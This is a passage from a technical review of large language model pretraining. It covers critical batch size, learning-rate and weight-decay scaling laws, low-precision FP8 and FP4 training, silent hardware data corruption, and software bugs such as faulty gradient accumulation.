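The gradient from a batch is only an estimate of the true gradient, which would come from averaging over all possible training text. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, used the error in this estimate to predict how large a batch is worth using. Suppose the gradients of single examples scatter around the true gradient G with covariance Σ. Averaging over B examples divides the variance by B, so the expected squared error, relative to the squared length of G, is

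tr(Σ) / (B |G|²) = B_simple / B, where B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|².

The trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components, and B_simple is called the gradient noise scale. If the batch is a hundredth of the noise scale, the squared error in the gradient estimate is 100 times the squared length of the true gradient. Each step is mostly noise, so doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per step. If the batch is 100 times the noise scale, the relative squared error is 1%. Two different batches would give nearly the same step, so doubling the batch wastes almost half the compute.

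For a whole run, the theory relates the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min/S_min, where S_min is the number of steps needed to reach a given loss with enormous batches, and E_min is the number of examples needed with tiny ones. A run with batch size B needs E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit) examples and S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B) steps. If the critical size is 4 million tokens, a batch of 1 million needs 1.25 times the minimum data and five times the minimum number of steps. A batch of 4 million needs twice the minimum of both, and a batch of 16 million needs five times the minimum data and 1.25 times the minimum number of steps.

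McCandlish's team tested the noise scale on eight tasks, from image classification to the video game Dota 2, and found that it predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. The noise scale rose during training as the loss fell. Larger models ended with higher values, apparently only because they reached lower losses. Kaplan and colleagues therefore fitted the critical batch size as a function of loss, and OpenAI used the noise scale when training GPT-3.

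### Critical batch size and the amount of data

Loss falls both when a model grows and when it trains on more text, so a law based on loss can't show which of the two raises the critical batch size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated the two effects using models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch size more strictly, as the size at which training takes 20% more tokens to reach the same loss than it does at the most efficient batch size.

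With the data fixed at about 3 billion tokens, the critical batch size grew only as N^0.087, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger could use a batch about 22% larger. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, it grew as D^0.47, where D is the number of tokens, or about threefold for ten times the tokens. The team also gave a theoretical reason for the weak effect of model size. Under muP, training hardly changes with width once a network is wide enough, so the critical batch size should hardly change either.

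In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Cerebras trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. Their data, context length, schedule and tuning all differed from Zhang's, but they found almost the same law, with critical batch size growing as roughly D^0.46. After conversion to a common definition, Zhang's values were about 19% higher. The batch size that gave the lowest loss grew a little more slowly, as about D^0.4. When Bergsma and colleagues plotted critical batch size against loss, as Kaplan had, the points for each model size fell on a separate line.

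Their law also fits an older result. For a training run of 85 billion tokens, it gives a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens. A team that trained BERT on that amount of text had found no further speed-up when they increased the batch size from 8.4 million tokens to 16.8 million.

The noise scale has been a less reliable estimate of the critical batch size. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical size directly at many points in the training of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. From each checkpoint they trained several branches for 2 billion tokens, multiplying the batch size by k and the learning rate by √k. They took the critical size to be the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 nats of the loss at smaller ones. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude below this size, and for the larger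 model it didn't follow the same trend. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in all directions, and neither assumption holds for language models trained with Adam.

In both models the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues followed this pattern when training a 1-billion-parameter model, starting with a small batch and doubling its size twice. This run took 43% fewer steps than the original and reached a slightly lower loss.

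It is unclear how this plateau fits with a critical batch size that grows as the square root of the number of training tokens. The plateau describes the critical size at a given moment in training, while the square-root rule describes a whole run. But if the momentary value stops rising, its average over ever longer runs must eventually level off too. Merrill's team leaves the question open, and their 2-billion-token branches may have been too short for the largest batches to catch up.

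The square-root rule is already useful for a scaling ladder. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a ladder in which each run's batch size is Zhang's critical size, minus a 20% safety margin, rounded down to a power of two. This gives a batch of about 262,000 tokens for a run of 1 billion tokens and 2.1 million for a run of 152 billion. A ladder with the same batch size in every run would waste the most data in its shortest runs, as Kaplan's did. If every run instead uses the same fraction of its critical size, the proportion of wasted data stays constant and the slope of the loss law is largely unaffected.

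### Lower learning rates for longer runs

For *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024), Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues trained more than 250 models on up to 800 billion tokens, with a batch of 0.5 million tokens in almost all runs. For each model size and training length, they fitted a parabola to the final loss against the logarithm of the peak learning rate, and took its lowest point as the best rate. The best rate fell as training got longer at every model size they tried, from 50 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

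For models of 760 million parameters or more, the best rates followed

η* = 0.00155 × N^(−0.23) × D^(−0.32),

with N in billions of parameters and D in billions of tokens. Ten times the tokens roughly halves the best rate. Small models were more sensitive. In the smallest, the best rate fell from 0.00154 at 25 billion tokens to 0.00061 at 100 billion, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.67. The formula therefore shouldn't be extended down to the bottom of a ladder.

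The trend was regular enough to extrapolate. For that smallest model, a law fitted at 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens predicted the best learning rates at 200 to 800 billion to within 10% to 15%. The best rate at 100 billion tokens would have been more than 3.5 times too high at 800 billion. muP didn't remove the effect, because it corrects for network size and not for the number of training steps.

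Bjorck and colleagues applied their method to the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model, which Meta trained on 1 trillion tokens at a peak learning rate of 3 × 10^-4. They predicted a best rate of 1.15 × 10^-4 by extrapolating from runs at most a tenth as long, but didn't test it in a full-length run. They also kept weight decay at 0.1 in all their runs, and changing it might have had some of the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

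### The warmup-stable-decay schedule

For years, most language models used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate follows half a cosine wave from its peak to a low value at the last step. The developer has to choose the length of the run in advance. As in Kaplan's runs, the loss halfway through is higher than the final loss of a run scheduled to be half as long.

The warmup-stable-decay schedule avoids this problem because it keeps the learning rate constant until a final decay that can begin at any time. A team can train one model at a constant rate, save checkpoints, and start a short decay from each. Suppose the team wants final losses at 20, 40, 80 and 160 billion tokens, with the decay taking the last fifth of each run. Four separate runs would process 300 billion tokens. Sharing a constant stretch of 128 billion tokens and adding decays of 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion would reduce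 the total to 188 billion.

The decays are worth the extra compute. When Lourie and colleagues added a final decay to the small runs used to fit their scaling law, the squared error of its predictions for larger models fell by 98%. Zhang's team replaced the decay with a method that takes less compute. They trained at a constant learning rate and evaluated a running average of the weights, which matched the cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules in their tests.

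A drawback of sharing one run is that all the horizons share its peak learning rate. If longer runs need lower rates, a rate that suits the longest branch will be too low for the shortest, and the resulting errors will vary systematically with the horizon. Comparing losses before the decay can also lead to the wrong choice of learning rate. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens and found that low rates gave lower losses during the constant stretch, but a higher rate gave the lowest loss after the decay.

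### How long AdamW remembers an update

Weight decay has a different purpose in these runs from its traditional one of preventing overfitting, which is unlikely when a model sees most of its text only once. AdamW's update can be written as

w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η u,

where u is the normalised gradient step. Every step removes a fraction ηλ of the old weights and adds something new. The weights are therefore a moving average of past updates, in which an update from k steps ago counts for about e^(−kηλ) as much as the latest one. The averaging timescale is 1/(ηλ) steps. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, it is 10,000 steps. An update that old retains 37% of its influence, and one three times as old retains 5%.

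Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, proposed setting weight decay through this timescale. They found that the best timescale, measured in passes through the dataset, stays roughly constant as the model and the dataset grow. In language-model training, which usually makes only one pass, the natural equivalent is to hold the timescale at a constant fraction of the run. That fraction is

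τ = B / (ηλD),

because a run has D/B steps. The formula implies that weight decay should rise in proportion to batch size if nothing else changes. Bergsma and colleagues confirmed this in a 610-million-parameter model for batches from 63 to 2,016 sequences of 2,048 tokens. But they found that the best fraction was not constant. It fell as the model saw more tokens per parameter, following approximately

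τ ≈ (D/N)^(−0.5).

The best timescale is about 22% of the run at 20 tokens per parameter and 7% at 200. Bergsma's team also checked the law on larger runs left out of the fit, one of which used about 1,000 times the compute of the smallest runs in the fit. This percentage may fall because a run with abundant data can discard older updates, which came from a worse model, and still average over enough text.

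The disagreement with Wang and Aitchison may arise partly because their experiments involved image tasks and repeated passes through the data. The two rules agree for a compute-optimal ladder, where tokens per parameter and the best fraction both stay constant. Under both rules, the product ηλ has to fall as the number of steps rises. The independent weight decay that Kosson and colleagues recommend for wider models keeps this product constant, so it needs a further correction when larger models also train for longer, as Kalra and Barkeshli had suspected.

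### A run made ten times longer

Take a model with 1 billion parameters that trains well on 20 billion tokens with a batch of 1 million tokens, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.224. Its timescale is 1/(0.001 × 0.224) ≈ 4,470 steps, or 22% of the run. The table shows several ways to adjust the settings for a run of 200 billion tokens.

| Approach | Batch (tokens) | Steps | Learning rate | Weight decay | Timescale (steps) | Share of run |
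|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1 million | 20,000 | 0.001 | 0.224 | 4,470 | 22% |
| Longer run, no changes | 1 million | 200,000 | 0.001 | 0.224 | 4,470 | 2.2% |
| Constant fraction | 1 million | 200,000 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 44,700 | 22% |
| *Power Lines*, same batch | 1 million | 200,000 | 0.001 | 0.071 | 14,100 | 7.1% |
| *Power Lines*, larger batch | 3.2 million | 63,200 | 0.001 | 0.224 | 4,470 | 7.1% |
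| Bjorck's lower learning rate | 1 million | 200,000 | 0.00048 | 0.224 | 9,300 | 4.7% |

If a run is ten times longer and nothing else changes, the final weights average over only the last few per cent of it. The constant-fraction rule divides weight decay by 10, whereas the *Power Lines* law divides it by 3.2. If batch size grows with the square root of the number of tokens, as the critical batch size does, the *Power Lines* law leaves weight decay unchanged. Developers who increase batch size this way may therefore be able to keep weight decay fixed for a model of fixed size.

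The last row suggests that the learning rates in Bjorck's experiments fell partly because weight decay was fixed, which left lowering η as the only way to lengthen the timescale. With λ fixed, the *Power Lines* law would cut the learning rate by a factor of 3.2 in this example, while Bjorck's formula cuts it by 2.1.

Bergsma and colleagues recommend changing weight decay instead of the learning rate, because high learning rates can cause loss spikes from which training never recovers. Tuning weight decay gave a lower loss than tuning the learning rate at six of eight batch sizes and tied at one, but most of the gaps were small. In a longer run at 200 tokens per parameter, the two approaches gave losses of 2.805 and 2.808, a difference about as large as the variation between random seeds.

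Weight decay can also vary within a run. Near equilibrium, the size of the weights is roughly proportional to √(η/λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, so the weights shrink as the schedule lowers η. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) lowers λ in proportion to η during the run, which keeps the size of the weights steady. In a 932-million-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained with the Muon optimiser, this method reached the ordinary run's best loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000.

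That is a large saving, but Apte compared the two methods with identical settings and didn't tune each one. At its peak learning rate, the ordinary run had a timescale of about 2,100 steps, or 0.6% of the run, whereas the *Power Lines* law gives about 4% at that model's 600 tokens per active parameter. The law comes from AdamW runs and may not hold for Muon, but the ordinary run's weight decay could well have been too strong. If so, weakening it might remove some of the gain.

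### Fitted laws for the best settings

Developers who fit laws for hyperparameters find the best settings on many small models and extrapolate them, much as they extrapolate loss. They don't need a theory of how each layer behaves, and they take their measurements on the same kind of network they intend to train. However, they have to search over model size, data and learning rate together, and often batch size as well.

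The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for its first language model, DeepSeek LLM, in 2024. It fitted batch size and learning rate to compute C alone, giving a batch of 0.292 C^0.327 tokens and a learning rate that falls as C^(−0.125). For 10^24 FLOPs, the batch would be about 21 million tokens. DeepSeek noticed that the best settings varied slightly between runs with equal compute but a different balance of parameters and tokens, as would be expected if batch size depends on tokens rather than compute. Even so, Bergsma's team found that, for models of current sizes, DeepSeek's batches generally lie between the most efficient size and the critical size.

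Step Law, a later fit, bases batch size on tokens alone and the learning rate on both parameters and tokens. Its best learning rate rises with the amount of data, the opposite of Bjorck's result. The main reason is probably that Bjorck's law assumes a fixed batch, while Step Law lets it grow, and larger batches favour higher rates. The table below compares several fits for a model of fixed size. The last column converts each to a fixed batch by assuming that the best rate is proportional to the square root of batch size, a common rule for Adam. It includes a fit by OpenEuroLLM, a European open-model project, and another by Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*

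| Fit | Best batch, exponent in D | Best learning rate, exponent in D | Same, at a fixed batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjorck and colleagues | fixed | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Zhou and colleagues | fixed | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Step Law | 0.57 | +0.31 | +0.02 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 0.46 | +0.09 | −0.14 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5 design | 0.49 | −0.15 | −0.39 |
| Wang and colleagues, OLMo3 design | 0.46 | −0.15 | −0.38 |

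The batch exponents agree well, and the conversion brings most of the learning-rate exponents closer together. Step Law remains an outlier under the square-root rule. If the best learning rate were instead proportional to batch size, as the timescale formula implies for fixed weight decay, Step Law's exponent would become −0.26. The studies also used different optimisers, schedules and parametrisations, so a developer can't safely apply another team's learning-rate law to their own training setup.

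### Fitting compared with transfer

Supporters of transfer methods such as muP prefer to tune settings on one small model and use rules to adjust them for larger ones, with separate learning rates for different layers. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer*, from Apple, adds a rule for the number of training tokens. Bergsma and colleagues combine transfer with fitted laws, using muP for width and the laws for batch size and weight decay.

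Zhou and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory compared fitting and transfer directly in January 2026. They used mixture-of-experts models with the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3, a batch of about 4 million tokens and a constant learning rate after warmup. For fitting, they trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters at up to seven learning rates for about 120 billion tokens. They extrapolated each loss curve to 500 billion tokens and found the best rate for every combination of model size N and number of training tokens D. The fitted rate was proportional to N^(−0.22) D^(−0.35), very close to what Bjorck had found for dense models with a cosine schedule.

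The transfer approach started with a learning rate and initial weight size tuned on a 2-billion-parameter model. It scaled these up with muP for width, CompleteP's rule for depth, an adjustment to weight decay, and Apple's rule for training length.

The team tested both approaches on models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, training each on 500 billion tokens. The fitted rate gave better benchmark results at both sizes. After a further 100 billion tokens with a decaying learning rate, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2% with transfer. On CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

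Zhou's team also tuned separate learning rates for the embeddings, output layer, router and hidden layers, and found that the best rate for each was close to the best overall rate. In a 4-billion-parameter model, separate rates changed the loss by no more than 0.01 nats late in training. When they removed query-key normalisation, the attention logits grew with width, as muP's theory predicts for standard parametrisation. They suggest that this normalisation now provides much of the balance between layers that muP was meant to provide.

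This is useful evidence that a single fitted rate can work well in a modern architecture, but it doesn't settle which approach is better. The transferred settings depended on several rules from different papers, and a fault in any of them would make transfer as a whole look worse. The weight-decay rule may be at fault. Zhou and colleagues describe changing weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, whereas Kosson and colleagues got good transfer by raising decay as the rate fell. The fitted law also has a weakness, because it is based on losses from the constant part of the schedule, where Wang's team found that low learning rates look better than they are. Zhou's team didn't test dense models or find out how far either method extrapolates.

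### Settings matter less as models grow

These methods may all work fairly well because large models are less sensitive to the exact settings. Lourie and colleagues found in 2026 that near-optimal configurations become more common with scale. Increasing either parameters or data while the other stayed small had little effect on how sensitive the loss was to the settings, but increasing both reduced the sensitivity sharply.

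At any one scale, loss depends on the hyperparameters in a simple way near their best values. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained 1,024 configurations each of a small language model, a fine-tuned text classifier and an image classifier. Near the optimum, the loss behaved like a quadratic function of the hyperparameters plus random noise of constant size. This region covered a third to a half of the search space.

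The 2026 study tried to connect these surfaces across model sizes with a single formula. It tested many simple formulas, but none captured the finer details, and it was hard to improve on one that assumed the settings do not change with scale. The team therefore tunes each small size separately, then uses simple rules to extrapolate the settings to large models.

Loss changes little near the best learning rate, which also explains how a forecast of loss can succeed while a forecast of the best learning rate fails. Wang and colleagues fitted both to runs of 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. The loss law was accurate to within 0.5% at up to about ten times the largest of those budgets. But even within the fitted range, the predicted learning rates differed from the best measured ones by an average of 35% for one architecture and 23% for the other.

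The error was larger in longer training. The ladder had used about 10 tokens per parameter for a 1-billion-parameter model, and the team then trained a model of that size on about 130 tokens per parameter. The learning rate they chose, 0.003, was 3.6 times the predicted optimum for that batch size. All eleven configurations they tried finished within 1% of the lowest loss, and the law overestimated the loss for all of them.

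The best and worst of those runs ended at 2.488 and 2.512 nats. The difference is only about 1%, but closing it would take about 20% more compute if the irreducible loss is 1.7 nats and the excess loss falls by 30% for each tenfold increase in compute, as in the invented example in the first section.

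## Numerical precision, faulty hardware and software errors, 2022 to 2026

A loss gap of 1% can also come from the chips and software used for training. Large runs use many more chips than small ones, often use lower numerical precision, and last long enough for some chips to malfunction. Each of these differences can change what the model learns as well as how fast it trains.

### Rounding and the order of addition

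Training software stores numbers in floating-point formats, which have a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a mantissa that holds the digits. The 16-bit format BF16, long the standard for language models, has only 7 mantissa bits. It can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the software adds the two 1s first, the total is 258.

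Most training software does its long sums in a 32-bit format, FP32, which makes rounding discrepancies far smaller but doesn't remove them. The gradient is a sum over every token in the batch, and its rounding depends on how the additions are grouped. With 8 chips, each one adds up an eighth of the batch, and then the software combines the eight partial sums. With 8,000 chips the grouping is different, so the same model, seed and data give slightly different weights. The order can vary even on a fixed set of chips, because much GPU code adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

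For forecasting, variation in summation order is mostly a small source of noise with no consistent direction. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1-trillion-token training run of a 30-billion-parameter model three times, and the final training losses differed by at most about 0.06%. That spread includes any effect of summation order.

Splitting the work across chips can also change the loss function itself. In a mixture-of-experts model, a penalty in the loss pushes the router to use all the experts about equally. If each chip calculates the penalty from its own few sequences, the router has to balance its choices within those sequences. If the software pools the counts from all chips first, the router only has to balance them over the whole batch. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a report on a 1-trillion-parameter model, found that the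 method of pooling mattered much more than the type of penalty. The team also found that limiting the number of tokens each expert accepted could change the results of their comparisons of balancing methods, so they removed the limit.

### Eight-bit training

Chips multiply matrices faster when the numbers have fewer bits. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 with 671 billion parameters, was the first large open model trained with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). Its training used FP8 mainly for the large matrix multiplications and kept the master copy of the weights in FP32.

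According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), Nvidia's H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products. In a test with random matrices, where each output was a sum of 4,096 products, the largest relative error was nearly 2%. The problem grows with the length of the sum, and wider models and larger batches both make the sums longer, so a series of narrow models would understate it. DeepSeek moved the partial sums into FP32 after every 128 products. It also gave each small group of numbers its own scale factor, so that one extreme value would not ruin the precision of a whole matrix.

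Before the main run, DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports a relative accuracy loss below 0.25% and credits the finer scaling and more precise addition for keeping it that low. The larger test model was about a third the size of the final one, which makes this stronger evidence than most small-scale checks. But DeepSeek trained the full model only once, so there is no BF16 run of the same size to compare it with.

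*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) interprets DeepSeek's success as evidence that earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough, arguing that DeepSeek would otherwise not have had to write its own low-level code. It also warns that developers may tune a new method to familiar architectures and settings, and recommends comparing new methods carefully with BF16.

Closing a small percentage gap in loss can take a lot of extra compute. In the invented example from the first section, a run of 10^24 FLOPs reaches a loss of 1.888 nats, with a floor of 1.7. A gap of 0.25% is about 0.005 nats, and closing it takes about 17% more compute. Closing a gap of 1% takes about 85% more, compared with about 20% for the similar gap near 2.5 nats at the end of the previous section. If a numerical format has a constant percentage gap, closing it therefore takes a larger percentage of extra compute as models improve.

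### Four-bit training

Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit numbers two to three times as fast as 8-bit ones. The usual 4-bit format can represent only zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To fit a wider range of values, the software divides each small block of numbers by a shared scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 12, the scale is 2. A value of 4.6 becomes 2.3, rounds to 2 and becomes 4 when multiplied by the scale again, while 0.4 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 numbers.

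Rounding to the nearest value can introduce a bias. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining*, point out that in FP4 everything between 1.75 and 2.5 rounds to 2, although the middle of that interval is 2.125. If values are spread evenly across the interval, rounding shrinks them by 0.125 on average. Random errors tend to cancel, but shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. If each of 200 successive multiplications lost 0.1% of the signal, about 18% would be lost in total. The normalisation layers of a real transformer should offset part of this loss by rescaling the signal.

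Stochastic rounding removes the bias by rounding 2.3 down to 2 70% of the time and up to 3 30% of the time, so the average is still 2.3. It adds noise, so most methods use it only for gradients. Another common technique, the random Hadamard transform, mixes the numbers in a block to spread out extreme values. Applying the same transform to both matrices being multiplied leaves their exact product unchanged.

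Nvidia did the longest of these runs, training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, and described it in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Agrusa and colleagues later combined the best parts of several methods in a recipe they call Mosaic. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) also used 4-bit numbers in the optimiser and in attention. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared ten low-precision set-ups on one 8-billion-parameter model.

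| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Final loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | slightly above 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (sparse) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | BF16 | 0.84% |
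| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | BF16 | 0.87% to 6.53% |

The gap doesn't clearly grow with model size. Zhao and colleagues measured gaps of 0.97%, 1.85% and 1.39% at 1.5, 7.9 and 124 billion parameters, using an evenly spaced set of 4-bit values that avoids the shrinkage bias. The smallest model was dense and the other two were mixture-of-experts models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. In a separate series of models from 10 million to 324 million parameters, the fitted gap shrank as compute increased. The choice of recipe affects the gap more, as the wide range in the last row of the table shows.

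Training length is more of a concern. In Nvidia's 10-trillion-token run, the gap stayed below 1% while the learning rate was constant and widened to just over 1.5% as it decayed. Agrusa and colleagues also saw the gap widen during the decay at both of their model sizes, possibly because a high learning rate already makes the weights jitter, and rounding errors matter more once that jitter fades. Nvidia found that switching to BF16 during the decay reduced the gap. Without such a switch, a forecast based on losses from the constant part of the schedule would underestimate the final gap caused by 4-bit numbers.

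Small runs can also lead developers to choose a recipe that fails later. A close variant of Mosaic had trained small models successfully with every layer in 4-bit precision. When Agrusa and colleagues tried this with Mosaic at 8 billion parameters, training diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. Keeping the last 15% of the layers in BF16 prevented the failure. In their other experiments, the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Nvidia likewise found that the random signs in its Hadamard transform made no difference in small models but helped larger ones in long runs.

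Even BF16 may make training unstable at large widths. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a talk about work at Argonne National Laboratory, describes an 80-billion-parameter model that failed within about 14 steps under three optimisers, although models with 2 billion and 20 billion parameters trained normally. The larger model's gradient became infinite one step before its loss did. Foreman blames BF16 at the model's width of 9,216 rather than the tuning. However, the suggested fix is a longer warmup with gradient clipping, so an optimiser problem of the kind described earlier could also have contributed.

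### Interruptions and silent errors

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 16,000 GPUs. During a 54-day period, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), attributes about 78% of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. GPU memory failures caused 72 stops, and software bugs caused 54. The job recovered automatically from almost all of the stops.

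A crash wastes time but needn't change what the model learns, provided the restart restores everything exactly. A chip that returns a wrong result without signaling an error is more dangerous. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and Meta attributed six of the 419 interruptions to it. The usual error-correcting codes protect stored data but can't detect an incorrect multiplication.

In its *Gemini* report (2023), Google said it expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. To find it, Google used deterministic replay, which runs the same step twice. If the software is fully reproducible, healthy chips give exactly the same numbers both times, so any difference points to a fault. Google also ran tests on idle machines and spare chips.

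During Gemini 2.5's training, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip to find the source. Finding a faulty chip took a few minutes, whereas it could take many hours in earlier large runs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google replayed about 0.25% of steps and that 6% of those replays revealed real hardware corruption, or roughly one confirmed corruption in every 6,700 steps. The low share of confirmed cases suggests that training measurements alone are a poor way to identify hardware corruption.

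### What silent corruption does to the loss

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic experiment, which paired 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's tests with healthy ones. Both nodes in each pair trained the same model with fully reproducible software, so any difference came from the faulty hardware. In the worst case, the error in a single step's gradient was 5.1% of the size of the true gradient.

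During pretraining, the loss was nearly identical on all nodes, but the weights on the faulty nodes drifted steadily away from those on the healthy ones. They drifted at similar speeds on most of the faulty nodes, although some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only pushed training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determined how fast the paths separated. Such an error acts much like a different random seed and should barely affect a forecast of the loss.

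Faulty nodes did more harm in fine-tuning than in pretraining. When the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral was fine-tuned on sets of multiple-choice questions, the loss spiked on some faulty nodes. Most of the affected models recovered, but on one node a spike near the end of training reduced accuracy on one task from about 91% to zero. The pretraining runs were short and each used a single node, so similar spikes might still occur in a long pretraining run.

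Other researchers have introduced errors deliberately, which lets them control where each fault occurs. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped single bits during matrix multiplications in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When they compared bit positions in the smallest model, only flips in the exponent measurably affected the loss. A flipped mantissa bit changes a BF16 number by at most 50%, but flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies it by 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38.

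Faults in the backward pass, where the software computes gradients, did the most harm. They raised the size of the gradient from about 2 to between 100 and 10^19. Clipping shortens such a gradient but leaves it pointing in the wrong direction. Faults in the forward pass mostly had brief effects. When Altenbernd and colleagues detected a harmful update, recomputing the latest step repaired the damage.

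Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of training steps, in two models with 124 million and 135 million parameters. Errors in the queries and keys of attention changed the loss only modestly at first but left the largest differences at the end of training. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused larger jumps that soon faded. The softmax in attention limits the immediate effect of a wrong query or key, but the model still attends to the wrong tokens and learns from the result. A check based only on sudden jumps in loss would miss these query and key errors.

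Both injection studies used fault rates far higher than those in normal operation, and real faults differ somewhat from the injected ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated GPU circuits in detail, found that only a minority of bit-flip errors involved a single bit. The experiments are therefore better evidence of where a model is vulnerable than of how much faults raise the loss in a typical large run.

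### Three software errors

Software bugs can be harder to find than hardware faults because they may affect every chip in the same way. Hugging Face encountered such a bug while training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. According to the company's own account, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the loss looked normal, but after about 1 trillion tokens the model performed worse on benchmarks than the smaller SmolLM2 had at a similar stage.

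The cause was a bug in the software for tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix across several GPUs. The software gave every GPU in a group the same random seed, so the pieces of a matrix started with identical values instead of independent ones. Identical pieces that process the same input tend to receive the same gradients, so training does little to make them differ, which wastes part of the network's capacity. The team confirmed the diagnosis by training a smaller model with and without the split, then restarted the main run from the beginning.

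SmolLM2 had not needed tensor parallelism, so the bug could not have appeared in it. A loss forecast from small models that each fitted on one GPU would probably have exposed the problem well before 1 trillion tokens, because the large model's loss would have been higher than predicted. If the small models had been split across GPUs in the same faulty way, the bug might have gone unnoticed.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team described a different kind of bug in a discussion the company published in April 2025. During the run, the team was investigating several problems whose symptoms seemed unrelated. Members voted on the most likely cause, and few suspected the actual one, a bug in the basic summation function of PyTorch, the widely used training library. The function failed only in a rare case that depended on the data, and fixing it cleared up all the symptoms. A short test on a small model could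 easily have missed it, and the failures were infrequent enough to dismiss as bad hardware.

The third error was in gradient accumulation, in which software splits a batch into portions that fit in memory and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. In October 2024 Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, reported that accumulation gave a different loss from processing the whole batch at once, although the two should be equivalent. Hugging Face confirmed the problem in its training library and fixed it.

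The library had averaged the loss within each portion and then averaged those averages. For portions with m₁, …, m_G tokens and total losses S₁, …, S_G, it computed

(1/G) Σ S_i/m_i instead of Σ S_i / Σ m_i.

Suppose one portion has 100 tokens with an average loss of 3, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 2. The correct average is 2.1, but the faulty formula gives 2.5. It gives each token in the short portion nine times the weight of one in the long portion, so both the reported loss and the gradients are wrong.

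The two formulas agree if every portion has the same number of tokens. This is true of most pretraining, where developers pack text into sequences of fixed length, so the error mattered mainly for fine-tuning. But it could also distort a scaling ladder if the portions had different numbers of tokens, because larger models need the batch split into smaller portions. For example, Altenbernd and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences for all their models but split each batch into 2 portions for the smallest model and 32 for the largest.

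### Reproducible training and its cost

Microsoft AI made its pretraining bitwise reproducible, which means that two runs with the same hardware, software and settings produce exactly the same model. This required several changes:

- Each worker receives its data in a fixed order, including after a restart.
- Checkpoints store the optimiser's state, the scale factors for 8-bit numbers, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators, as well as the weights.
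- GPU code adds numbers in a prescribed order and breaks ties in expert routing consistently.
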